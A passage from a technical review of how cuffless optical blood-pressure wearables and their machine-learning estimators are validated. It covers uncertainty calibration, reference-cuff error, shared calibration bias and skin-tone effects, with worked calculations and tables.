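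Without either method, the network's average stated uncertainty rose by about 16%, from 10.9 mmHg on new VitalDB patients to 12.6 on PPG-BP, while its MAE rose by about half, from 12.8 to 19.3. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, a range meant to contain the true pressure 95% of the time would already be too narrow for the VitalDB patients, containing it about 83% of the time, and would contain it about 70% of the time for PPG-BP.

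Disagreement among the ensemble's five networks rose more sharply, from 4.0 mmHg on VitalDB patients to 10.7 mmHg on PPG-BP. Ensembles were also generally more accurate on unfamiliar data, although dropout did better on BCG and about as well on Sensors.

The team then adjusted the ranges after training, using 45 held-out VitalDB patients. This is called recalibration, though it involves no cuff. Temperature scaling multiplies every predicted variance by one number. Isotonic regression fits a rising curve that maps predicted variance to actual squared error. Conformal prediction widens the ranges until they contain the required share of the held-out readings. Its coverage guarantee holds only if new people resemble the held-out patients, which is in doubt here.

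They scored the ranges with the Winkler score, where lower is better. It is the width of the range, plus a penalty if the true pressure falls outside:

$$\text{score} = \text{width} + \frac{2}{\alpha}\times\text{distance outside the range}$$

For a 95% range, *α* is 0.05, so a range 40 mmHg wide scores 40 if it contains the true pressure and 240 if it misses by 5 mmHg. Averaged over the 68% and 95% ranges, an estimator with an error SD of 8 mmHg and perfectly honest ranges would score about 31. The best systolic results for each dataset were:

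| Test data | Lowest MAE (mmHg) | Lowest range score (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|
| New VitalDB patients | 12.2 | 62 |
| BCG | 10.7 | 58 |
| Sensors | 17.4 | 98 |
| PPG-BP | 16.8 | 89 |
| UCI | 18.8 | 106 |

Adjustment helped most where the original ranges were worst. It cut the score for 95% ranges on VitalDB patients from 403 to about 80 for networks trained with heavy dropout to output only a pressure. It also helped on unfamiliar data, but it was unstable for some ensembles on PPG-BP. The best combination of methods varied between datasets, so a developer couldn't have known in advance which to choose.

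Coverage alone does not make a range useful. Shen and colleagues used conformal prediction to obtain ranges with close to the intended coverage on Aurora's daily-life data. But with an average systolic error of 14 mmHg, a typical 95% range would have to extend about 34 mmHg either way. For a reading of 130 mmHg, the range would be 96 to 164 mmHg, which is too wide to guide treatment. The two criteria in ISO 81060-2 apply only to the pressure a device displays, so a device could pass them even if its ranges were badly wrong.

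### Can one pulse shape go with many pressures?

If two heartbeats produce the same optical signal at different pressures, no network can distinguish those pressures using the signal alone. Mehta and colleagues cut recordings into two-second windows and searched for pairs with nearly identical curves but systolic pressures more than 8 mmHg apart. In MIMIC, 33.2% of windows had such a match from the same patient, and 15.0% had one from another patient. In Aurora, the figures were 13.9% and 16.2%. When they searched MIMIC the same way for heart rates more than 8 beats a minute apart, only 0.75% of windows had a match from the same patient.

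This is good evidence that the task is harder than measuring heart rate, but it doesn't show how large the error must be. If two identical curves go with pressures of 120 and 128 mmHg, an estimate of 124 is wrong by only 4 mmHg for each. The percentages don't show how far the differences between pairs exceed 8 mmHg. A window also counts if just one matching window has a pressure that is too different, even if hundreds of others have the right pressure.

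Their other measure was mutual information, the amount by which knowing the signal reduces uncertainty about the pressure. They divided it by the pressure's total uncertainty, or entropy. Hand-made features from Aurora captured 9.8% of the entropy of blood pressure and 87.7% of the entropy of heart rate. Features a network learned from the raw curve captured 12.9% of the entropy of blood pressure on MIMIC and 8.7% on Aurora.

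A figure of 9.8% sounds hopeless, but it is not a share of variation. Suppose that pressures follow a bell curve with an SD of *S*, and that an estimator leaves bell-curve errors with an SD of *E*. If the entropy is worked out in mmHg, the share captured is

$$\frac{\ln(S/E)}{\ln\!\left(S\sqrt{2\pi e}\right)}$$

If *S* is 20 mmHg, an estimator that just met the limit of 8 mmHg would capture only 21%. A share of 9.8% corresponds to an error SD of 13 mmHg, or about 17 mmHg if Mehta and colleagues first rescaled the pressures to an SD of 1. Both values exceed the limit, but by much less than one would expect from the contrast with heart rate.

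The measure is also a lower bound on the information in the full signal, because features computed from a signal can lose information but cannot add any. Mehta and colleagues allow that the signal may lack the needed information, or that present sensors may be too noisy to capture it, but they don't claim to have proved the task impossible.

In the Aktiia data, estimates from wrist PPG had a correlation of 0.63 with the systolic cuff readings of new people. Defenders of optical sensing can cite this as evidence that the signal contains real information about blood pressure, but it is not far from the sceptics' result. If pressures vary with an SD of 20 mmHg, a correlation of 0.63 leaves errors with an SD of about 15.5 mmHg. The two sides disagree mostly over whether more or better signal could close the remaining gap.

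There is little evidence on whether deep-learning estimators stay accurate on new people. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Blood Pressure Estimation from Multi-Wavelength PPG Using Curriculum-Adversarial Learning*, used recordings at four wavelengths of light from 180 people and kept the test group out of training. They first trained the network to separate people with hypertension from people without it. To discourage the network from relying on recognising individuals, they also penalised it whenever a second network could identify the person from its internal features. The mean absolute error was 14.2 mmHg systolic and 6.4 mmHg diastolic. Only 52% of systolic estimates were within 10 mmHg of the reference, while the old British protocol required 75% for a pass. Using four wavelengths beat the best single wavelength by only 0.7 mmHg, in a test group of about 35 people.

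### Validation studies and benchmarks catch different failures

A validation study prevents most of the faults described above. Investigators recruit volunteers after the developer has finished the algorithm, so the volunteers cannot have been in the training set. They test the device as sold, with its own sensor, filters and software, and must judge it by limits a committee set beforehand. In a benchmark, by contrast, researchers can compare nine training sets and report the best. A 10% improvement over the previous model counts as progress even if the SD is 18. González and colleagues say that a model which does well on their benchmark must still pass standard validation.

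The protection fails if the manufacturer uses the study's data for development. If a wristband fails on 85 people, and its manufacturer retrains the model on their data and invites some of them back for a second study, that study has subject leakage. The second study needs new volunteers, and the investigators need to know what data the manufacturer has used for development since the first.

Validation volunteers can also be too similar to the people in the training data. A developer who collects training data at one clinic and validates the device on 85 other patients there has in effect done a subject-wise split within one dataset. The pressure quotas guarantee a spread of readings, but the volunteers may still share a narrow range of diseases, drugs and skin temperatures. In the cross-dataset test, one network trained on VitalDB had a systolic MAE of 10.1 mmHg on the BCG volunteers, whose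 average age was 34, and 25.1 mmHg on the intensive-care recordings in UCI.

Benchmarks have the advantage of including more people. If a device fails badly on one person in 100, a study of 85 people has a 43% chance of missing all such people. The chance falls to 6% with PulseDB's 279 held-out test patients and is negligible with the 1,195 in the Sensors dataset. The number of people matters here, not the number of windows. PulseDB's test patients supply 111,600 windows, but 400 windows from one person are little help in predicting how a device will work on the next.

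Other researchers can also rerun a benchmark. Mehta and colleagues found the leak in PPG2ABP because its code and data were public. Outsiders can't check a commercial wristband for the same kind of error if its maker keeps the validation data private.

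## What happens when the reference readings are noisy?

Developers train models on reference readings and investigators judge devices by them, so errors in the readings affect both. In a validation study, random errors in the reference make a device look less accurate than it is. In training, random errors mostly average out, but if the readings are consistently too high or too low, the model learns that error.

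### Adding up the errors

The error that investigators record is the device's error minus the reference's. If the two are independent, their variances (the squares of their SDs) add up:

$$SD_{observed}^2 = SD_{device}^2 + SD_{reference}^2$$

If the reference has an SD of 5 mmHg, a device meets the limit of 8 only if its own SD is at most √(8² − 5²), or 6.2 mmHg. The allowance shrinks quickly as the reference gets worse:

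| SD of reference error (mmHg) | Largest SD a passing device can have (mmHg) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 6.2 |
| 7 | 3.9 |
| 8 | 0 |

Noise also makes good and bad devices harder to tell apart. Against a reference with an SD of 7, a device with an SD of 3 scores 7.6 and one with an SD of 6 scores 9.2. The second device's SD is twice as large, but its score is only about a fifth higher.

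### Two listeners and a moving target

ISO 81060-2 limits this noise by using two observers, discarding readings on which they differ by more than 4 mmHg, and averaging neighbouring readings. The observers agree closely. In *Validation of the RBP‐9000c Oscillometric Blood Pressure Monitor in the General Population*, the systolic differences between them had an SD of 1.6 mmHg. In *Validation of the ABPMpro ambulatory blood pressure monitor in the general population*, the SD was 0.9 mmHg, but the observers also differed by more than 4 mmHg on 50 readings, so the discard rule makes their agreement look better than it was.

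Two observers can also make the same error. They listen to the same artery while the cuff's pressure falls by 2 to 3 mmHg a second, so at 60 heartbeats a minute both may hear the first beat when the cuff is already 2 or 3 mmHg below systolic pressure. Each observer's readings vary from one attempt to the next, too. In *Quantitative Assessment of Blood Pressure Measurement Accuracy and Variability*, ten observers without medical training repeated their own manual systolic readings with an SD of 2.2 mmHg.

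The patient's own pressure adds more noise, because it varies naturally with breathing, heart rhythm and the tone of the arteries, as *A Comparison and Calibration of a Wrist-Worn Blood Pressure Monitor* explains. To measure the effect on validation, the ISO committees took data from 120 people and scored an observers' reading as if it had come from a device. They compared it with the observers' other readings in three ways:

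| Reference | Mean systolic error (mmHg) | SD (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading before | −0.8 | 5.7 |
| Reading after | 0.6 | 5.5 |
| Average of both | −0.1 | 4.7 |

Trained listeners tested against their own readings would therefore have an SD of about 4.7 mmHg. Listeners disagree with each other so little that most of this must be real change in the person's pressure between readings. If a monitor just meets the limit of 8 mmHg, the SD of its own error is probably about 6.5 mmHg. The Withings monitor, at 4.8 mmHg, scored about as well as a listener would have.

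The committees discussed excluding more people with unsteady pressure but feared losing too many participants. They offer another method in which the observers listen on one arm while the device measures on the other, and the two swap sides between readings. This removes the time gap between the reference and device measurements but requires a correction for the difference between the arms. It would suit a wristband because a cuff on the same arm cuts off the blood flow that the sensor records.

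When the reference is an arterial line, ISO 81060-2 allows for variation by counting a device reading as having no error if it falls within one SD of the average pressure during the device's measurement. In ISO's example, the diastolic range is 73 to 82 mmHg. A device reading of 76 has an error of 0, and a reading of 70 has an error of −3, although it is 7.5 below the middle of the range. This method can understate the spread of a device's errors. If the range extends 5 mmHg either side of the average and the device's errors around that average follow a bell curve with an SD of 10, the SD calculated under the standard is about 6.5.

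### A day with an automatic cuff

In ambulatory studies the reference is an automatic cuff, which also has errors. The ABPMpro, one such cuff, passed its validation with a systolic SD of 7.3 mmHg at rest and 7.9 mmHg while people pedalled an exercise bike (measuring as the cuff inflates). Subtracting the variance due to listeners and pressure changes (an SD of 4.7 mmHg) leaves an SD of about 5.6 mmHg at rest for the monitor itself. The errors of a wearable tested against it would need an SD of 5.7 mmHg or less to keep the SD of the differences under 8 mmHg, even with perfectly matched timing.

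In daily life, the cuff and the sensor rarely take readings at the same time, and movement disturbs the cuff. Hongyo and colleagues note that cuff inflation can also wake people and raise their blood pressure. The cuff may then correctly record a higher pressure than the sleeper had a minute earlier.

Investigators can restrict the comparison to readings taken close together. *Patient preferences for ambulatory blood pressure monitoring devices*, which compared a wrist cuff with an arm cuff, used only pairs taken no more than five minutes apart with heart rates within five beats a minute of each other. This removes mismatches but also favours readings taken at calm moments.

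Averaging works better. If single cuff readings have a random SD of 7.5 mmHg and a person has 32 while awake and 16 asleep, the random error in the difference between the two averages has an SD of

$$7.5 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{32} + \tfrac{1}{16}} \approx 2.3$$

The subtraction also removes any fixed error that the cuff makes on that person, which is a strength of the European awake/asleep test. *Validation of ring-type cuffless blood pressure (BP) monitoring device* applied this test to a calibrated ring in 35 people. The differences between the falls in systolic pressure measured by the ring and by the cuff had an SD of 6.5 mmHg, within the limit of 8 mmHg.

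Averaging cannot remove the error that comes from cuff inflation waking people. If inflation raises every night reading by 5 mmHg, the cuff understates the fall during sleep by 5 mmHg, and a wearable that measures the fall correctly appears to overstate it by the same amount. This can't explain the error in Alysis-001, which showed a smaller fall than the cuff did. If the cuff also understated the fall, the software's real shortfall was larger than 4.2 mmHg.

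We can also use the sum of variances to question results that look too good. In RECAMO's 24-hour comparison, the absolute systolic differences between the CardioWatch and the cuff had a mean of 3.65 mmHg and an SD of 4.57, so the signed differences had an SD of at most 5.9. If that cuff was as noisy as the ABPMpro, the CardioWatch's own errors would have had an SD under 2 mmHg, which is hard to believe. Either the hospital's cuff was much less noisy than the ABPMpro or the two devices shared some of their errors.

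### What a model learns from wrong labels

In training, the reference readings are the labels. Let *P* be the true pressure, *f* the model's estimate and *y* the label, which is *P* plus a random error that averages zero and has nothing to do with the signal. The average squared error that training minimises is then

$$E\left[(f-y)^2\right] = E\left[(f-P)^2\right] + SD_{label}^2$$

The last term is the same for every model, so noisy labels don't change which model is best. They do make the best model harder to find, because a network trained on little data can fit the noise. With more data the noise averages out. The average of 100 independent labels, each with an SD of 7.5 mmHg, has an SD of 0.75 mmHg.

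The labels have to be independent. If a developer cuts the minute around one cuff reading into six windows, all six labels contain the same error.

More data does not help when the reference readings are wrong in a consistent direction. Bassil and Agarwal (2025), in *Underestimation of systolic pressure in cuff-based blood pressure measurement*, cite an analysis of 74 studies in which cuffs read systolic pressure an average of 5.7 mmHg lower, and diastolic pressure 5.5 mmHg higher, than the pressure inside the artery. They modeled the arm with water tanks and a flat, collapsible tube to find out why systolic readings are low. An inflated cuff cuts off the vessels below it, and the pressure there drops. The lower that pressure was in their rig, the later the tube reopened as the cuff deflated. With 70 mmHg upstream and 20 downstream, it reopened at a cuff pressure of 61, an error of 9 mmHg.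 They don't apply the rig's numbers to people, whose blood pressure pulses and whose arteries are different from the tube.

A model trained on cuff readings learns to read systolic pressure too low, as a cuff does. A model trained on arterial lines, as most hospital-trained networks are, would fail against auscultation even if it estimated the pressure inside the artery perfectly. It would read about 5.7 mmHg too high for systolic pressure and 5.5 mmHg too low for diastolic, and both errors exceed the 5 mmHg limit. The FDA draft bases the choice of reference on the type of device, so the same model might fail as an occasional monitor and pass as a continuous one.

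Cuff error also varies by brand. *Mean arterial pressure differences between cuff oscillometric and invasive blood pressure* compared readings from several automatic cuffs with pressure measured in the aorta, the body's main artery. The average systolic difference ranged from −8.8 to +5.1 mmHg, depending on the study and device. A model trained only on readings from one brand learns that brand's error.

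A model can also learn a cuff's errors on individual people. ISO notes that diabetes and artery disease, which change how easily arteries stretch, can make monitors inaccurate. Pulse shape also depends on how easily arteries stretch, so a model may learn to use it to identify people the cuff misreads and reproduce the error. Potail and colleagues note more generally that a low error on a database shows only that the algorithm reproduces that database's reference labels.

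A delay between the optical signal and the cuff reading used as its label can also bias the labels. In the ISO committees' data, a reading was on average 0.8 mmHg below the one before it and 0.6 mmHg above the one after, because people's pressure fell as they sat. These differences are small, but pressure falls much faster after exercise. If it drops by 5 mmHg a minute and the developer always takes the cuff reading a minute after the optical recording, every label is 5 mmHg too low for its signal. If rises and falls are equally common, the delay mostly adds random noise.

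### Why high pressure reads low

Noise in the light signal has a different effect from noise in the labels. When the signal says little about pressure, a model trained to minimise squared error does best by staying near the average. The formula is the one for calibrated devices, with the population average *μ* in place of the calibration reading:

$$\text{average estimate} = \mu + w\,(P-\mu)$$

For the best such model, *w* is the square of the correlation between its estimates and the true pressures. The correlation of 0.63 in Aktiia's data would make *w* about 0.4. If the average pressure is 130 mmHg, that gives:

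| True pressure | Average estimate | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 118 | +18 |
| 130 | 130 | 0 |
| 150 | 138 | −12 |
| 170 | 146 | −24 |

The typical person with a systolic pressure of 150 mmHg appears to be under the 140 mmHg threshold for hypertension, even though the mean error over the whole group is zero. Perfect labels and unlimited data would not fix this misreading, because the cause is the weak signal.

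A developer could cancel the pull toward the average by dividing each estimate's distance from the average by 0.4. If pressures have an SD of 20 mmHg, this would raise the SD of the error from 15.5 to 24.5 mmHg, so a developer who picks the model with the lowest error will keep the pull.

A plot of error against pressure shows the pattern as a downward slope, with points above zero on the left and below it on the right. Potail and colleagues describe a case in which errors are near zero at normal pressures and increasingly negative at high ones. The slope depends on the horizontal axis. In the example above, the error falls by 0.6 mmHg for every 1 mmHg rise in true pressure, but it shows no slope when plotted against the device's estimate. Plotting it against the average of device and reference, the usual choice, gives a slope of about −0.55.

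A noisy reference slightly tilts the plot of device error against reference reading, even for a flawless device, because the highest reference readings are partly high by chance. If the reference's random error has an SD of 5 mmHg and true pressures have an SD of 20 mmHg, the device would seem to read about 2.4 mmHg low at reference readings 40 mmHg above average. A steeper slope comes from a fault in the device or the reference method. *Accuracy of cuff blood pressure and systolic blood pressure amplification* reports a mild fault of this kind in cuffs, which read systolic pressure too high at low pressures and too low at high ones compared with an arterial line in the upper arm.

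### When one cuff calibrates and tests the device

The sum of variances assumes that the device's errors and the reference's are independent, but calibration can make them dependent. Suppose an automatic cuff always reads one person 12 mmHg too low. At a true pressure of 150 mmHg, it shows 138, and so does the wristband calibrated with it. If investigators test the wristband against the same cuff, they record an error of zero, although both devices read 12 mmHg too low.

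Hu, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Validating cuffless continuous blood pressure monitoring devices*, describe calibration as "zeroing out" the bias, including the cuff's own error. They recommend using a validated reference device other than the one used for calibration. A second unit of the same model wouldn't be enough, because an automatic cuff's error on a person comes largely from the formula its brand uses.

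The shared error can be large even with a validated cuff. For the ABPMpro, the SD of systolic errors fell only from 7.3 mmHg for single readings to 6.0 mmHg for each person's average. By the reasoning used earlier for the Withings monitor, the ABPMpro's recurring error varies from person to person with an SD of about 5 mmHg.

Suppose a cuff with that recurring error also reads 6 mmHg low on average. A wristband calibrated with it adds errors of its own with an SD of 7, and the random error in the test readings has an SD of 3:

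| | Tested against the same cuff | Tested against an accurate reference |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error (mmHg) | 0 | −6 |
| SD of error (mmHg) | 7.6 | 9.1 |
| Criterion 1 | Pass | Fail |

Following the FDA draft would reveal this wristband's problem, because the agency wants testing to represent the device's intended use, including its calibration. If users will calibrate with an automatic cuff, the investigators should too, and then test the device against the two listeners. A manufacturer that calibrated with the listeners' readings instead would hide a different problem, the error from users' own cuffs. Yu and Lowe cite a report that over 30% of home cuffs are inaccurate. If a wristband has an SD of 7 after careful calibration, calibrating it with a home cuff that has a recurring error of 5 raises the SD to 8.6.

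Home and 24-hour studies are more exposed to shared cuff error because they use automatic cuffs both to calibrate the sensor and to take the reference readings. In RECAMO, van Vliet and colleagues calibrated the CardioWatch with an automatic cuff, and the daily reference readings over 28 days also came from automatic cuffs. If shared cuff error had made the daily results look better than they were, the CardioWatch's measured error should have grown on day 28, when observers took the reference readings with a mercury gauge. Instead, it shrank. This is some reassurance, although the observers' readings were probably less noisy than the patients', which could also have reduced the measured error.

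The worst case is testing a device on its own calibration readings. *Photoplethysmography-Based Blood Pressure Monitoring Could Improve Patient Outcome during Anesthesia Induction* excluded those readings from its analysis because each would have added an artificial error of zero.

### Which remedies are worth the cost?

The cuff can be checked against a better reference in a sample of people, but the sample can't be very small. In *Accuracy of cuff blood pressure and systolic blood pressure amplification*, the differences between cuff and arterial line readings had an SD of 11.9 mmHg. With 30 people, the estimate of the cuff's average error would be uncertain by about 4 mmHg either way, nearly as much as the 5 mmHg limit. Reducing that uncertainty to 2 mmHg would take about 136 people. ISO also advises against using arterial lines on people solely to test a monitor, so the sample would consist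 of patients who already need one. Two trained listeners are a more realistic reference for checking the automatic cuff in a wearable study.

Repeated readings are easy to take but reduce only random error. Three readings per person lowered the ABPMpro's SD from 7.3 to 6.0, and a hundred would not lower it much below 5. For training, a developer with a fixed number of cuff readings usually gains more by measuring new people than by repeating readings on the same people, because recurring errors differ between people and can average out across them.

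The best way to find systematic errors in the training labels is to test the model against a different reference method from the one that produced them. Investigators need to know the usual offset between the two methods, or they will mistake the gap between cuffs and arterial lines for model error. A device that people will use to check for hypertension should be judged on the cuff's scale, because the thresholds for diagnosis and the evidence on treatment come from cuff readings.

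Reporting the size of the reference error takes almost no extra work. Any team that follows ISO 81060-2 already has four reference readings per person and could repeat the committees' calculation by scoring a middle reading as if it came from a device. The FDA draft applies ISO's limits but does not call for reporting this error.

Manufacturers shouldn't be free to subtract the reference error before comparing their result with the limit, because they could then pass by assuming a noisy enough reference. An observed SD of 8.6 becomes 7.0 if the assumed reference SD is 5, and 5.0 if it is 7. Cuff monitors must meet the same limit of 8 with the reference noise left in, so a wearable judged after subtraction would face an easier test.

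## Does accuracy change with skin tone, and would a validation study detect it?

The accuracy of oxygen readings changes with skin tone. Studies of heart rate readings conflict, and hardly any have checked blood pressure. A wristband that gave inaccurate blood pressure readings for people with dark skin could still pass a validation study of 85 people, because the usual limits apply to all participants' errors combined.

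### What melanin does to the signal

Melanin, the pigment that makes skin dark, sits mainly in the epidermis, the thin outer layer of skin. This layer contains no blood vessels, so a sensor's light must cross it to reach the blood and cross it again on the way back. Melanin absorbs ultraviolet light most strongly and absorbs visible light less towards the red end of the spectrum, according to *Investigating the accuracy of Garmin PPG sensors on differing skin types*. It therefore blocks much more of the green light that most wrist devices use than it does of infrared light.

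If the epidermis lets through a fraction *T* of the light each way, the detector receives

$$T^2 \times (\text{steady part} + \text{pulsing part})$$

Some invented values of *T* show how much the colour of the lamp matters:

| Lamp | *T*, pale skin | *T*, dark skin | Pulse in dark skin, as a share of the pulse in pale skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.80 | 0.30 | 14% |
| Infrared | 0.95 | 0.80 | 71% |

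The steady and pulsing parts shrink by the same factor, so in this simple model the pulse keeps its shape. But the detector's electrical noise doesn't shrink. Noise equal to 1% of the green pulse's height in pale skin would be 7% of its height in dark skin. A brighter lamp can make up some of the loss, but it uses more battery power.

Noise affects the measured timing of a pulse less than its measured shape. To time a pulse, software only has to locate its steep rise, and it can average over several beats. Many shape features come from the curve's second derivative, which software calculates by adding the samples on either side of a point and subtracting twice the sample at that point. On a smooth curve these terms nearly cancel, but independent noise in the three samples combines to about 2.4 times the noise in one. Potail and colleagues also expect pigment to affect timing less than shape.

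The optical signal may depend on the wearer's skin tone. *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026) describes models trained to predict the skin type of 823 people in the Aurora data from their PPG recordings. The best model was right 55% of the time. Random guessing among six equally common types would be right 17% of the time, but always naming the most common type could do much better if the types were unevenly represented, so the result doesn't show how strongly the signal depends on skin tone.

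If people with dark skin in the training data have higher blood pressure on average, a model could lower its training error by raising its estimate whenever a pulse signal looks as if it came from dark skin. It would then read too high for people with dark skin and normal blood pressure.

### Three ways to record skin tone

The Fitzpatrick scale has six types, from I (palest) to VI (darkest). Doctors designed it to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, originally in white patients. In the Garmin study, participants answered ten questions on topics such as eye colour and sunburn, and their total score determined their type. The *Good Practice Guide* warns that such labels are subjective and could easily be one type off.

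The Monk Skin Tone scale has ten shades, and an observer picks the closest match. It distinguishes more shades of dark skin than Fitzpatrick's scale does. *Demographic bias in public remote photoplethysmography datasets* notes that no official conversion between the two exists. Researchers therefore can't reliably combine studies that used different scales.

The third method uses an instrument. A colorimeter measures the skin's lightness *L\** (from 0 for black to 100 for white) and its yellowness *b\**, which together give the individual typology angle (ITA):

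$$\text{ITA} = \arctan\!\left(\frac{L^* - 50}{b^*}\right) \times \frac{180}{\pi}$$

Pale skin with *L\** of 65 and *b\** of 15 has an ITA of 45°, while very dark skin with *L\** of 30 and *b\** of 12 has one of −59°. The cut-off for "dark" varies a lot between studies, so a study may find no difference only because it included few people with very dark skin.

### Oxygen, heart rate and blood pressure

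A pulse oximeter, usually a clip on the fingertip, estimates the percentage of haemoglobin in arterial blood that carries oxygen. FDA's draft guidance *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) cites laboratory studies, one from 2005, in which some oximeters were less accurate on dark skin, especially at low oxygen levels. The usual error is a reading that is too high, which can hide a dangerous shortage of oxygen.

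The simple model above doesn't predict this error. An oximeter divides the pulse in red light and the pulse in infrared light by the steady part of each signal, then compares the results, so *T* should cancel. One possible explanation is that a lamp emits a band of wavelengths and melanin absorbs the shorter ones more strongly, so the light that reaches the blood is slightly redder than the oximeter's formula assumes. A developer of blood pressure software therefore can't rely on normalising the signal to remove the effect of pigment.

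The FDA cautions that a link between skin tone and error doesn't prove that pigment is the cause, and its advisers thought poor circulation explained some of the difference. To isolate the effect of pigment, Osorio-Sanchez, May and Kyriacou (2025) built an artificial finger with a silicone vessel and interchangeable pale, medium and dark skin layers (*Evaluation of skin pigmentation effect on photoplethysmography signals*). This setup can show how pigment affects the light, but not how it would affect a blood pressure model's readings in a living person.

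Heart rate should be the easiest quantity to measure through dark skin, because software only has to count pulses. Bent and colleagues found no significant effect of skin tone, but Potail and colleagues describe studies with larger heart-rate errors in darker skin. *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality* tested an Apple watch, a Garmin watch and a SlateSafety band during rest, exercise and recovery. It measured skin colour by ITA, whereas four earlier studies that found no effect, including Bent's, used subjective scales. Darker skin predicted larger errors only on the SlateSafety band, and the difference was only about one beat a minute.

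However, people with dark skin had more outliers on all three devices and more unexplained gaps in the data from the Apple and SlateSafety devices. An average error calculated from the readings that remain can look equal across skin tones even when the device fails more often on one group. (The study counted an ITA below 10° as dark, which includes many people with brown skin.)

There is very little direct evidence on whether skin tone affects the accuracy of blood pressure readings. Of the 86 studies that Cisnal and colleagues reviewed, one reported participants' skin tone and two reported their ethnicity. Some studies broke down their results by sex, age or stage of hypertension, but the review lists no breakdown by skin tone. Potail and colleagues consider a skin-tone bias in cuffless blood pressure readings plausible but not demonstrated, and BIHS describes the effect as not yet well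 quantified.

One recent exception, cited by Adewumi and Oladunni, is a field evaluation in Nigeria published in *BMJ Open* in 2026. It looked at skin tone in blood pressure screening with a camera that films the skin from a distance. Lighting and head movement affect a camera much more than a sensor strapped to the wrist, so even a clear result would not settle whether a watch's accuracy changes with skin tone.

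### How pulse oximeters passed while misreading dark skin

The main accuracy score for oximeters, which the FDA calls Arms, is the root mean square difference between the oximeter's readings and blood samples, pooled across everyone in the study. The FDA's 2013 guidance recommended testing at least ten people, including at least two with dark skin, or 15% of the group if that was more.

Suppose an oximeter has no average error on eight volunteers and reads 3.5 percentage points too high on the other two, who have dark skin. If its readings scatter with an SD of 2 points on everyone, then

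$$A_{rms} = \sqrt{2^2 + 0.2 \times 3.5^2} \approx 2.5$$

That is below the 3-point limit in the FDA's new draft, but a patient with dark skin and a true oxygen level of 86% would typically see a reading of 89 or 90%.

The FDA warned the public about the problem in February 2021, during the Covid pandemic. According to the agency's timeline on FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* page, it then paid for two studies in hospital patients, held advisory meetings in 2022 and 2024, and issued the draft guidance in January 2025. Its cuffless draft, a year later, adopted the same Monk bands but little else:

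| | Oximeter draft, 2025 | Cuffless blood pressure draft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | At least 150 | At least 85 in each population |
| Share in Monk 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10 | At least 25% in each | At least 25% in each |
| Measured skin colour | ITA at the forehead and under the sensor | None recommended |
| Darkest band | At least half with an ITA of −50° or lower | No further condition |
| Largest difference in average error between bands | Under 1.5 points at oxygen levels above 85%, under 3.5 points from 70% to 85% | No limit |
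| Missing readings | Manufacturer keeps everyone enrolled in the analysis and reports gaps | No rule |

Without a rule on the darkest band, a cuffless study could fill its quota for Monk 8–10 entirely with people at 8.

The oximeter draft also puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer by requiring the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference to lie inside the limit. A study that is too small fails because its interval is too wide. In an ordinary comparison, the same study would find no significant difference, and readers may take this to mean that there is none. The draft also excludes from the test anyone whose data helped set the oximeter's formula, which prevents the leakage that makes many blood pressure models look more accurate than they are.

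The rules are still not in force. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed the final oximeter guidance as "under construction." In October 2026, the FDA moved it up to its second-tier list for fiscal 2027, which covers documents the agency will publish if resources permit, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The draft also asks manufacturers to re-evaluate oximeters already on sale, according to MedTech Dive. At least one company, Medtronic, has acted without waiting for the final version, announcing FDA clearance of a new oximeter processor that it designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones.

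### Who took part in the blood pressure studies

The two wristband studies that came closest to the European protocol have no data on very dark skin. Van Vliet and colleagues recorded the Fitzpatrick type of everyone in RECAMO, the study of the CardioWatch:

| Fitzpatrick type | 28-day group | 24-hour group |
|---|---|---|
| I–II | 138 (92%) | 36 (90%) |
| III–IV | 12 (8%) | 4 (10%) |
| V–VI | 0 | 0 |

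The Delft study did not exclude anyone for skin colour. It recruited at one hospital, and the European recommendations it followed set quotas for sex and blood pressure but not for skin tone.

The Alysis-001 study by Hongyo and colleagues excluded wrists with "very high melanin levels (e.g., Fitzpatrick type V-VI)" where the sensor couldn't reliably pick up a signal. The wristband has red and infrared lamps as well as green, so longer wavelengths evidently didn't solve the problem. The team checked that accuracy was consistent across sex, age, body mass index, medication and blood pressure, and described the software as robust across diverse patients. The study gives no evidence that the device is accurate for people with very dark skin, and some evidence that it may not work for them at all.

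Giving no reading is safer than giving a wrong one, and the team deserves credit for publishing the criterion. But buyers would need to see it on the label, and a score calculated only from people with usable signals doesn't show how many people the device can't read.

A study like either of these would not be enough under the FDA's cuffless draft, which would need 22 people in Monk 8–10 for a sample of 85. The oximeter draft recommends keeping every enrolled person in the analysis, but that would not have brought such people into the Alysis-001 study, because the exclusion came before enrolment. A quota requires a study to enrol them.

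### A biased device can meet the pooled limits

Having people with dark skin in the sample doesn't guarantee that the result will reflect their errors. Suppose a wristband reads 8 mmHg too high on average for a quarter of its users and 1 mmHg too low for the rest. Within each group, single readings scatter with an SD of 6 mmHg and per-person averages with an SD of 5. The pooled mean error is

$$0.25 \times 8 + 0.75 \times (-1) = 1.25$$

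The groups' averages are 9 mmHg apart, which adds 0.25 × 0.75 × 9², or 15.2, to the variance. The pooled SDs are therefore

$$\sqrt{6^2 + 15.2} \approx 7.2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{5^2 + 15.2} \approx 6.3$$

The first is under criterion 1's limit of 8 mmHg. The second is under criterion 2's limit, which is about 6.8 for a mean error of 1.25. The wristband passes, although the two groups of users have very different devices:

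| | Three quarters of users | One quarter of users |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error (mmHg) | −1 | +8 |
| Share of people whose average error is within 10 mmHg | 95% | 66% |

AAMI wanted that share to be at least 85%. The pooled share is 88%, so the wristband meets the aim overall but falls far short of it for a quarter of its users.

The smaller the group, the larger the error that can go unnoticed. If the affected users made up one in twenty participants, the wristband could read 20 mmHg too high for them and still meet both criteria. The quota of 25% limits how biased a passing device can be, but a biased device can still pass.

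Extra scatter is also easy to miss. If single readings had an SD of 10 mmHg in the darkest band and 6 in everyone else, with no mean error in either group, the pooled SD would be 7.2 mmHg.

### Why a resting test can make a device look fair

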